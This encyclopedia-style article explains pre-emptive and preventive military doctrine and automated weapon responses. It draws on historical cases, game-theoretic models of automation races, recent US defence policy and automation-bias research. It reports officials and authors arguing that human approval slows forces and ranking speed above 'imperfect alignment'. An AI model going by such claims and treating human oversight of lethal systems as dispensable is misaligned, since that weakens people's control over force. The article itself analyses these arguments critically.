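# Pre-emptive military doctrines and automated responses in AI-enabled warfare

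## What pre-emption and automated response mean, and how the argument connects them

A pre-emptive military doctrine is a declared or planned policy of striking an enemy first once stated warning signs appear. An automated response is a military action that a machine starts when conditions people set in advance are met, whether or not a human can veto it. Pre-emption is much older than artificial intelligence, and a simple automated response doesn't need AI. One argument about AI-enabled warfare connects the two. A state that fears a rival's faster, more automated forces may automate its own, come to see striking first as prudent, and so give its rivals the same fear.

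### A hypothetical crisis

Suppose two neighbouring countries, Eastland and Westland, dispute a border province. Eastland's air-defence batteries can fire at incoming missiles on their own. Its counter-fire system tracks shells in flight, works out which guns fired them and shoots back after fifteen seconds unless an officer cancels. A strike-planning program uses satellite images and intercepted radio traffic to give commanders a ranked list of Westland's launchers and airfields, but no aircraft takes off until a general signs the order. Westland has similar equipment.

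One evening Westland moves missile launchers out of their garrisons for what it describes as an exercise. Eastland's planning program matches the movement to its stored pattern for an attack and estimates a 60 per cent chance of an attack before morning. By midnight the launchers will have scattered into forest, where Eastland cannot find them. Eastland raises its alert and switches its batteries to automatic fire. Westland's sensors detect the change, and its software raises its estimate of the chance that Eastland will attack.

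If Eastland bombs the launchers before midnight, it makes a pre-emptive strike, which is an attack a state makes because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. If it had bombed the launcher factory two years earlier, that would have been a preventive strike, which aims to stop a threat that is not imminent but that the attacker expects to grow. If Eastland waits until it is attacked and then fires back, it retaliates.

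### Pre-emptive, preventive and retaliatory force

Pre-emption and prevention differ in motive as well as timing. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and colleagues, describes pre-emption as the choice of a state that would rather strike first than second, and prevention as the choice of one that would rather fight now than later, usually because it expects the military balance to turn against it. The two require different intelligence. Before a pre-emptive strike, the enemy's weapons already exist, and the difficulty is judging whether the enemy has decided to use them. Before a preventive strike, the attacker has to forecast weapons that do not yet exist, and it tends to infer hostile intent from the character of a leader or regime because it rarely has evidence of a specific plan of attack.

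The standard example of pre-emption is the Six-Day War of 1967, which grew out of a false warning. In mid-May, as RAND recounts, the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israeli brigades were massing to invade Syria. President Gamal Abdel Nasser sent his chief of staff to check. The chief of staff found no such build-up, but by then Egyptian troops were already moving into the Sinai peninsula. Nasser then demanded that UN peacekeepers leave and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, thought the first five minutes of any war would be decisive: "The question is who will attack the other's airfields first." On 5 June Israel attacked Egypt's airfields, and Egypt lost 304 of its 419 warplanes.

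RAND researchers consider the Six-Day War of 1967 arguably the only unambiguous pre-emptive war of the preceding century, and historians dispute even that one. Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, counts a strike as pre-emptive only if there is an acute crisis with both sides' forces on high alert, the two sides have roughly equal offensive strength, and both have offensive weapons that a first blow could destroy. He accepts that the two sides were roughly equal in 1967. But he argues that diplomacy had eased the crisis by late May, and he infers from Israel's programme of concrete aircraft shelters that its planes were far safer than Egypt's. He also cites a CIA appraisal that Egypt's troops in Sinai held defensive positions.

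American analysts doubted that Israel was in mortal danger. *Getting it Right* (2005), by the CIA historian David Robarge, recounts that on 23 May the agency judged Israel able to hold off Arab attacks on all fronts at once. Two days later it dismissed a gloomier Israeli estimate as probably a gambit to win American support. These judgements concern Israel's ability to survive an attack much more than whether one was coming. Oren's *Did Israel Want the Six Day War?* draws on Israeli state archives to defend Israel's motives, and concludes that the government was desperate to avoid war and tried every diplomatic avenue. That is compatible with much of what Kurtulus says, since a reluctant government can still strike an enemy that was not about to attack. According to the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War*, the conventional view among historians is that miscalculation and misperception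 drew both leaders into a war neither wanted.

The dispute is partly about definition. If pre-emption depends on what the state that strikes first believes, then a government that sincerely mistakes an exercise for a coming attack and strikes is still pre-empting. Kurtulus also requires material conditions, and would class that case as an unintentional war. The belief-based definition is more useful for automated warning, because a software error can lead a government to pre-empt an attack that nobody had planned. Whether the law would excuse such a strike is a separate question. It falls under anticipatory self-defence, the contested claim that a state may use force before an armed attack on it has begun. The answer depends on imminence, meaning how near and how certain the attack must be.

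Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981 was preventive. Two years earlier, Israeli intelligence had estimated that Iraq could have a crude nuclear device ready to test by 1985. The Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) does not allege that an Iraqi attack was imminent. Israel argued that the reactor would start up in July or September, that bombing it after that would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, and that Iraq would go on to make atomic bombs for use against Israeli cities. The opportunity to strike was therefore about to end, although the threat was still years away.

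The UN Security Council's unanimous *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. In a letter of 19 June 1981, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wrote that she could not accept it as "an essential pre-emptive act of self-defence". Her correspondent had evidently wanted to call the raid pre-emptive, as governments often do, because the word is more respectable. Inside Israel, opponents of the raid had also worried that it might set a norm that the Soviet Union could use to justify attacking Israel's own nuclear facilities.

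Israel's raid on Samu' in November 1966, months before the 1967 war, is a clear case of retaliation. The Palestinian group al-Fatah had been attacking Israel, sometimes from Jordan, and Oren writes that Israel launched a large reprisal raid on the West Bank village, which it believed was a base for such attacks. Retaliation does not require predicting what an enemy will do, but it does require correctly judging who attacked. Launch on warning, a policy of retaliating when sensors report an attack but before it lands, partly reintroduces the need for prediction.

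Real decisions often mix these motives. According to RAND, German leaders in 1914 expected Russia to grow too strong to defeat, which is a preventive reason for war. Once the July crisis began, Germany, Russia and France each also wanted to move before the others could, which is a pre-emptive reason. Automation can create a preventive motive when a state fears the automated force that a rival will have in five years, and a pre-emptive one when there is an alarm about launchers leaving their garrisons tonight.

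### Automated response and the position of the human

In the hypothetical crisis, Eastland's air defence and counter-fire are automated responses. Its strike-planning program is a decision-support system, which is software that sorts data, flags threats or proposes targets while a human gives the order. The difference is who starts the action, and it can shrink in practice if commanders approve whatever the software proposes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

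Three phrases describe where the human stands:

- **In the loop:** a human must approve each action, as Eastland's general does with air strikes.
- **On the loop:** a human can only stop an action, like the officer with fifteen seconds to cancel counter-fire.
- **Out of the loop:** a human does neither. Eastland's air-defence batteries work this way once they are on automatic, although people chose the setting.

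A single military can use all three at once, so a reader learns little from hearing that a country "has automated" its forces. The level of automation can also change within minutes, as it does when Eastland raises its alert.

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). American policy is based on the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed platforms with a remote operator or a crew on board. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised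 ones, which can cause dangerous oversights in deployment.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating a software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, Eastland's planning program would need the same scrutiny as its missiles. This matters for arguments about pre-emption because the software that recommends a first strike may never fire anything itself.

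### First-strike advantage, crisis stability and the security dilemma

In RAND's analysis, whether Eastland should strike before midnight depends on how certain it is that Westland will otherwise attack and how large Eastland's first-strike advantage is. A state's first-strike advantage is how much better it expects to fare by attacking first than by being attacked first.

A little algebra shows how the two interact. Let W be the value Eastland places on peace, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which Westland does. The first-strike advantage is F − S. If Eastland believes that Westland will attack with probability p, striking beats waiting when

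F > pS + (1 − p)W, or equivalently p > (W − F) / (W − S).

If Eastland values peace at 0, a war it starts at −40 and a war Westland starts at −100, it does better to attack first when the chance of a Westland attack is above 40 per cent. The program's estimate of 60 per cent is above that threshold, so attacking is the better choice. If Eastland hides and hardens its forces so that a war Westland starts is valued at only −50, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, and waiting is the better choice on the same estimate.

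F has to include political losses as well as military ones. In October 1973 Israel had advance word that Egypt and Syria were about to attack but chose not to pre-empt, largely because it feared losing American support. p also changes, because Westland can make the same calculation, see that Eastland is tempted to strike first, and become more likely to attack as a result. Eastland can foresee this too.

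Crisis stability means that no side in a crisis gains by striking first. During the Cold War, Kurtulus notes, the United States pursued it by making nuclear weapons less vulnerable, so that neither superpower would have to choose between using its weapons and losing them. The security dilemma develops more slowly. One state's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both may end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. Eastland may have bought its automated counter-fire only to protect its border towns, but Westland's planners see guns that can fire back within seconds and must consider whether they have other uses.

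### The argument in five links

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. **A rival automates.** One state gives machines a larger part in its air defence, counter-fire or strike planning, and other states notice.
2. **Pressure grows to do the same.** The other states conclude that forces moving at human speed would lose, and they automate too.
3. **Automated forces make striking first more attractive.** Leaders expect less time to react, or more to gain from hitting the enemy's sensors and launchers before those can act.
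4. **Pre-emptive doctrine becomes normal.** States write first strikes into their plans and declared policies. Normalisation follows when others come to expect such strikes, states repeat them and condemnation stops.
5. **Suspicion grows and feeds further automation.** Each state knows that its rivals plan to strike on warning, reads their preparations in that light, and automates more, which returns the sequence to its start.

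Each link can fail while the others hold, so the whole argument is less likely to be true than any single link. If each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time. But some of the danger does not depend on all five links. Automated forces could make a single crisis worse even if pre-emptive doctrine never spread, and pre-emptive doctrine could spread for reasons unrelated to automation, such as fear of nuclear proliferation or terrorism.

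The claim that rivals are automating fails if governments and manufacturers advertise more automation than armies deploy, so battlefield use and deployment records are better evidence than announcements. Even where the automation is real, a rival could buy decoys, disperse its forces or harden its bases instead of copying it. To show that competitive pressure drove a purchase, budgets and planning documents would have to cite the rival's systems as the reason, and simpler explanations, such as a shortage of soldiers, would have to fit the evidence less well.

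Models and experiments can both help determine whether automation favours striking first. In the algebra above, automation could raise F by making attacks more effective. It could also raise S by helping defenders survive, or lower F by making retaliation more certain, and both changes favour waiting. War games can test how people and AI systems choose under such conditions, although players do not face real deaths. Records of actual crises are stronger evidence, but they are few, and governments keep many of them secret.

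Evidence that pre-emptive doctrine is spreading would come from what states publish, what they do, and how others react when a state strikes first. One strike or one condemnation is weak evidence. Researchers need a series of cases to tell whether reactions are weakening, and they have to count pre-emptive strikes separately from preventive strikes that are labelled pre-emptive. If suspicion is growing, it should show up in intelligence assessments, alert levels and new orders for automated systems. Researchers also need to compare current suspicion with what states believed beforehand, because rivals that already assumed the worst of each other can't become much more suspicious.

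## Why a rival's automation creates pressure to automate

A state that watches a rival automate may fear most that its own forces will be too slow. Military writers usually explain this fear with the decision cycle, which the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd divided into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. In Eastland's counter-fire system, radar tracks the incoming shells (observe), software works out which guns fired them (orient), an officer has fifteen seconds to cancel the return fire (decide), and Eastland's guns fire if the officer does not cancel (act). The cycle then starts again because Westland's guns have moved.

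### When speed matters

Finishing the cycle sooner helps when the situation is about to change. Suppose Westland's missile launchers stay in place for ten minutes after firing. Eastland can hit a launcher if it needs nine minutes to find and strike it, but if it needs twelve, the launcher will have moved. Cutting the time from nine minutes to two gains Eastland little until Westland's crews learn to leave after five. The speed each side needs depends on its opponent, so one side's progress puts pressure on the other.

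Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, describes the same effect on a larger scale. When targeting takes minutes instead of hours, an enemy has less chance to adapt, even though the weapons are no more destructive. In *Effects of AI-Enhanced Decision-Making on Air Force Doctrine*, White (2024), a US Air Force major, imagines an AI that finds and strikes targets in far less time than one planning cycle for American air operations, before an enemy can field countermeasures. He concedes that keeping a human in the loop would remove much of the moral difficulty but would also slow the system down.

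A missile that travels one kilometre per second and appears on radar thirty kilometres away arrives in thirty seconds. If the crew needs twenty seconds to understand the alarm and ten to get permission, it has no time left to shoot. This is a good reason to automate missile defence, even if humans aim and fire all of the enemy's missiles.

Deciding whether to go to war can take weeks, so small gains in speed matter less than they do in combat. Egyptian troops moved into Sinai in mid-May 1967 and Israel attacked on 5 June, so Israel's government had about three weeks to decide. Software that saved its analysts an hour would hardly have mattered to that decision, although minutes mattered a great deal once the planes were in the air.

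Hunting mobile launchers falls between these cases, and there automation can give humans more time. If ten minutes are available and software cuts the analysis from eight minutes to one, the commander has nine minutes left to think instead of two. Commanders may use that time to think or may fire sooner, depending on their own choice and their orders.

### Two games

Suppose Eastland and Westland both have programs that plan strikes. Each country must decide whether to restrain, by continuing to require a general's signature for attacks, or to automate, by letting its programs order attacks without one. The numbers below show how much Eastland values each outcome. Westland's values are the same with the roles reversed.

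In the first version, a state does best when it alone automates:

| Eastland's choice | Westland restrains | Westland automates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Automate | 4 | 2 |

Let q be the probability that Westland restrains. Eastland's expected values are:

Restrain: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Automate: 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q

Eastland scores one point more by automating, whatever q is, so it doesn't need to know what Westland intends. Westland reasons the same way. Both automate and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

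Now suppose that a state does best when both restrain, perhaps because an automated force might start a war that nobody wanted:

| Eastland's choice | Westland restrains | Westland automates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 1 |
| Automate | 3 | 2 |

Restrain: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

Automate: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Restraint is at least as good for Eastland as automation when 1 + 3q ≥ 2 + q, which means q ≥ 0.5. If Eastland thinks Westland is 70 per cent likely to restrain, restraint is worth 3.1 and automation 2.7. At 30 per cent, restraint is worth 1.9 and automation 2.3. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them chases a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable, and which one the two states reach depends on how much they trust each other.

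The 50 per cent threshold depends on the values chosen. If restraining alone would probably mean losing a war, Eastland might value it at −1 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent. If Eastland could catch up within weeks of discovering that Westland had automated, restraining alone might be worth 1.5, which lowers the threshold to about 33 per cent. A state that keeps tested software ready but switched off can therefore restrain itself with less confidence that its rival will do the same, though the rival may find that software alarming.

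### Which game are states playing?

The two games differ in whether automating alone is better than mutual restraint. That depends partly on how large the advantage would be and how long it would last. If Westland can copy or steal Eastland's software within months, Eastland will soon be in the bottom right-hand cell. The comparison also depends on how often the software would attack the wrong target and how serious the consequences would be. The answer can differ by task. A state might sensibly automate its missile defence whatever its rival does, and still prefer that neither side automate its bombers.

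Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower two of its payoffs. The payoff for racing against a racing rival falls from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, level with mutual restraint, because rivals could steal the technology or sabotage the leader. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their revised table racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival races, so the table alone is a poor argument for restraint.

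Their better argument is that one state's choice changes the other's. Suppose, in the prisoner's dilemma above, that Westland watches Eastland before choosing. If Westland restrains 80 per cent of the time when Eastland restrains, and 20 per cent of the time when Eastland automates, restraint is worth 1 + 2(0.8) = 2.6 to Eastland and automation is worth 2 + 2(0.2) = 2.4. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if it raises the chance of a restrained rival by more than 50 percentage points. That is a large effect, and it requires Westland to see whether Eastland has restrained. This is harder than spotting a new airfield, because a change in who signs the order doesn't show up in satellite photographs.

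White sorts the same four cases without giving them numbers, and suggests that AI on both sides might in a way be the best of them. He thinks it could lead to a stalemate like the Cold War's, with intelligent machines replacing nuclear weapons as the deterrent. If he is right, mutual automation should be valued higher than it is in either table, and there is less reason for restraint. He also expects a war between two such forces to consume enormous resources for tiny gains, and thinks one human mistake could briefly upset the balance.

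### What governments say and what they have

American officials mostly talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In passages quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", alignment being how reliably an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

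Several officials have cited rivals as the reason to move quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth* reports a November 2025 speech in which Secretary Hegseth said that speed would ensure "we can outpace our adversaries" in fields including AI and cyber operations. DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026) describes his January plans for AI and drones in similar terms. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more specific about the threat. *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems* (Stassis, 2026) reports his warning in September 2026 that autonomous systems would hunt American formations. But the military could also adapt to that threat by hiding, dispersing or jamming instead of automating.

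Much of this talk is about faster procurement, and Hegseth's November speech was about buying weapons. According to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law that slows the delivery of AI. Faster procurement can get drones to soldiers sooner without changing who approves a strike, but a rival that hears "speed wins" may not distinguish faster procurement from a change in who approves strikes.

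The planned Autonomous Warfare Command shows how mixed the motives for automating can be. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. His lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt". According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that lags behind technological change. Its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. These reasons don't depend on a rival having faster decision software, since cheap drones would be worth buying even if humans flew all of them.

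The command also isn't operating yet. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, and *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would add its own component. In a 30 November memo obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the project's leaders plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January and aim for initial operations by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, if Congress does not provide it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

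*Strategy and AI, Part I* (M.L.R. Smith, Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that NATO declared its decision-support system, the Maven Smart System, fully operational in August 2026 after extensive testing across its operational command. About 550 people used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, where headquarters staff relied on it to follow events and support the decision cycle. This shows officers using software to help them decide, but it doesn't show that NATO has let machines start attacks or that it bought Maven because a rival had something similar.

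Chinese strategists write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout command, information processing and operational planning. According to Watson, decision-support systems are central to the idea, and the aim is to understand a situation and act before the enemy can organise a response. This sounds much like the American ambition, and planners in each country can cite the other's writings as a reason to automate faster. But Watson's main source for the doctrine is a primer that the American research organisation CNA published in October 2021, which is better evidence of what Chinese analysts wanted at the time than of what Chinese units have in 2026.

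### The case for matching a rival

In *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue for matching rivals. They want the United States to lead in developing "empowered military AI", meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently. They argue that biology limits human judgement, since people tire, forget and get emotional. They also expect future battles to move too fast for anyone to approve each action, and overloaded officers to take risky shortcuts that undermine the AI they are supposed to supervise. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall would still let people monitor the AI, as long as they did not try to intervene.

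Hill and Gerras then say "simple game theory" suggests that Russia and China will both feel compelled to develop such systems for fear of an American lead, even if they share some Western worries about machines that kill. They give no payoffs, so in effect they assume that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. They also give two motives that have little to do with American technology. Both countries are short of young people to recruit, and authoritarian rulers like weapons that cannot join a coup.

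Those domestic motives strengthen the case for matching and weaken the claim that rivalry drives automation. If Russia would automate anyway because it lacks soldiers, q is low, and automating is the better choice in both of the games above. American restraint would then achieve little, but American automation would not have caused Russia's. If fear of the United States is the main motive, American restraint might make Russia and China less likely to automate. Hill and Gerras don't try to estimate how much each motive matters, which they need to know before they can say what the United States would lose through restraint.

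They doubt arms control will stop these systems from appearing, but think it could prevent a costly and destabilising race if the United States negotiates from strength: "There is no seat at the arms control table without arms." They also want AI tested rigorously against human experts. They would accept that it cannot beat the best humans only after honest attempts had failed, probably for decades and at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars or more, which sets a very high bar for sceptics. Even if a system outperformed every general in a simulated battle, it could still be wrong to put it in charge of starting a real one.

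White's advice is more varied, and some of it doesn't involve copying the rival. If only the enemy has AI, he would first try sanctions and negotiation to buy time. If fighting starts, he would jam the enemy's data links, feed its software false information and attack its power supply. He would also let junior officers make more decisions, which speeds up the cycle while leaving a human in charge of each action. These measures have drawbacks, because power grids also serve civilians and junior officers make mistakes, but they give a state facing a faster rival more than two choices.

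### The case against hurrying

Some critics doubt that speed is worth so much. Smith distinguishes judgement from intelligence, the capacity to gather information and reason from it, and argues that judgement becomes more important as machine analysis becomes common. If both headquarters can produce good options in seconds, neither gains much from having them, and the outcome depends on who chooses better. He leaves open whether AI might one day exercise judgement too. Watson accepts that tempo is an advantage but thinks the winner will be whoever can "decide faster without losing control". *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues more broadly that Western countries have put too much faith in unmanned systems and too little in numbers of people. If that is right, a state could automate before its rival and still lose a long war because it has too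 few soldiers.

Adoption is also slower than the speeches suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the Pentagon has historically deployed too little AI. The Pentagon also has a board to remove barriers to adoption, which implies that some remain. Michael was arguing for faster adoption, but a planner in Beijing could take his remark as a reason to relax, since an announced American system may be years from use. Slow adoption gives rivals time to check whether a threat is real, although a cautious planner may prefer to assume that it is.

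However, it is hard to check how far a rival has automated. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. They see little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and suggest that some Americans who claim it is, many of them in the technology industry, may be exaggerating the threat. They also warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe that a race is under way. Their subject is superintelligence, and China could be in no hurry to build that while moving quickly on drones and targeting software, but the difficulty of counting applies to both.

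Bad intelligence doesn't change a state's best choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where automating is better whatever the rival does, but in the stag hunt it can lead a state to choose wrongly. Suppose Westland is 70 per cent likely to choose restraint, but Eastland's analysts put the chance at 30 per cent. Eastland automates, expecting a payoff of 2.3, when restraint would have been worth 3.1 on average. Conversely, if the true chance is 30 per cent and Eastland trusts Westland, it gets 1.9 on average when automating would have given it 2.3. The pessimistic mistake is harder to discover afterwards, because once Westland sees that Eastland has automated, its own best choice is to automate, and Eastland's analysts will conclude that they were right.

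## How automated responses work and where they fail

Phalanx, which the US Navy has used since 1980, is a simple example of automated missile defence. It combines a six-barrelled gun, which can fire 75 rounds a second, with its own search and tracking radars. Ships rely on it when their other defences have failed.

### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a missile is flying towards a ship at 300 metres per second, and Phalanx's radar picks it up five kilometres away. The missile will hit in about 17 seconds.

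1. Detection: the search radar registers a moving object.
2. Tracking: repeated radar echoes give the object's position, speed and course.
3. Classification: the software checks whether the object is approaching, whether it could hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum. It doesn't identify the object and can't tell friend from foe.
4. Matching against engagement rules: the software compares the results with limits that the crew set in advance.
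5. Veto: in manual mode, the gun fires only if a crew member presses a button. In automatic mode it needs no button, and the crew can only order it to hold fire.
6. Firing: the gun opens fire once the object is in range. The radar follows the bullets as well as the missile, so the software can correct the aim.

An anti-ship missile one mile away can be five seconds from impact. In January 2024, a Houthi missile came within roughly a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. According to published figures, Goalkeeper, a similar Dutch gun, destroys a missile travelling at twice the speed of sound 5.5 seconds after detecting it. The crew can review little in that time, so their main decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic.

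Larger systems apply more complicated rules. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land, so the battery need not fire at those heading for open ground. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, lets crews write rules in advance about which tracks to engage. Patriot, the US Army's air-defence system, distinguishes aircraft from missiles by how they fly.

Keeping such a system switched off also carries risks. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and did not fire.

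### From interception to striking first

Phalanx intercepts weapons that are already in flight. A military could also automate return fire at the launcher, or a strike on the launcher before it fires. Return fire depends more on guesses about people than interception does, and a pre-emptive strike depends on them most.

To intercept an object, a defensive system must predict where it will be a few seconds from now. Intent doesn't matter, since a ship must stop a missile fired by accident just as it must stop any other. A mistake usually wastes ammunition, although it can also kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

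When Eastland considers returning fire, it at least knows that someone has fired. Radar can trace a shell back to where it was fired, but it can't show who is there now. Westland's gunners may have driven off, or a militia may have fired from beside a hospital, hoping to draw Eastland into a war with Westland. Someone also has to judge whether the shot was deliberate and whether replying is worth a wider fight.

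Before a launch, there is nothing in the air to track. A launcher leaving its garrison looks much the same whether Westland is holding an exercise, bluffing, hiding from an attack it expects from Eastland, or preparing to fire. These cases differ in what Westland's leaders intend, and the leaders may not have decided yet.

Surprise attacks are also rare, which makes even good warning software unreliable. Suppose Eastland's program flags 99 per cent of real attack preparations and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless launcher movements. If one movement in 1,000 precedes an attack, the chance that a flagged movement is a real one is

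(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9 per cent.

If one movement in 67 precedes an attack, the same formula gives a 60 per cent chance of attack, which was the program's estimate in the hypothetical crisis. With the payoffs used there, Eastland should strike if the chance of attack is above 40 per cent. Two planners with the same program and the same satellite image could reach opposite decisions if they disagree about how often Westland's launcher movements lead to war. That rate is higher in a crisis than in a quiet year, but no sensor measures it and nobody knows how much higher it is.

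The reasons for automating interception therefore don't apply to a strike before launch. Eastland has until midnight to decide about the launchers, whereas a ship's crew has seconds. Engineers can test Phalanx against target drones as often as they can afford, but they have very few real surprise attacks on which to test warning software. A good record in missile defence is evidence that software can track objects, but it is little evidence that software can judge what a government will do. And if Eastland destroys a launcher, it may never find out whether Westland would have fired it.

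The gap narrows once a war is under way, because an army hunting enemy launchers doesn't need to guess whether the enemy is hostile. It still has to identify its targets correctly, and both humans and machines have made mistakes doing this.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis system tracked the plane correctly. According to the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Aegis recordings show the plane climbing and transmitting a transponder code of the kind airliners use.

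The crew came to believe that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. One operator reported a military transponder code, which the investigators thought he had probably picked up from another aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Others called out that the plane was descending and speeding up. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on the plane.

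Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The crew was under fire and expected an air attack, and the investigators thought stress had led some crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation. The display made this easier because the large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small one.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the case as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. They write that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. That overstates what Aegis did, because it only displayed a code, a course and an altitude, and the crew had to work out what kind of plane it was. Their error was mainly misreading correct data, rather than overruling correct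 advice. Telling crews to trust the computer would not have been enough to prevent this, because they needed a better display and calmer procedures.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base and killed both airmen. The software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew believed it was heading for them.

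The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry blamed several failures in findings published in 2004. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so it lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused much more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

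On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that the system's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. He says an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending an attack, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. Humans formally controlled the launch but did not realise what their order would do.

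Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the two Patriot accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, with an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reached a similar view in 2005, finding that operators had learned to trust the software. Such trust suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel counted nine ballistic missile attacks on areas that Patriot defended. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to detecting the nine real attacks.

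### Experiments on automation bias

These cases show that people can trust a machine too much or too little, but not how often they do either. Horowitz and Kahn tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

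In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. In the other rounds, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Their willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell with their background in AI, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Participants who had done well when practising also switched less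 often.

However, the advice was often right, so changing an answer did not necessarily show automation bias. The participants were also members of the public, and misidentifying a plane had no real consequences.

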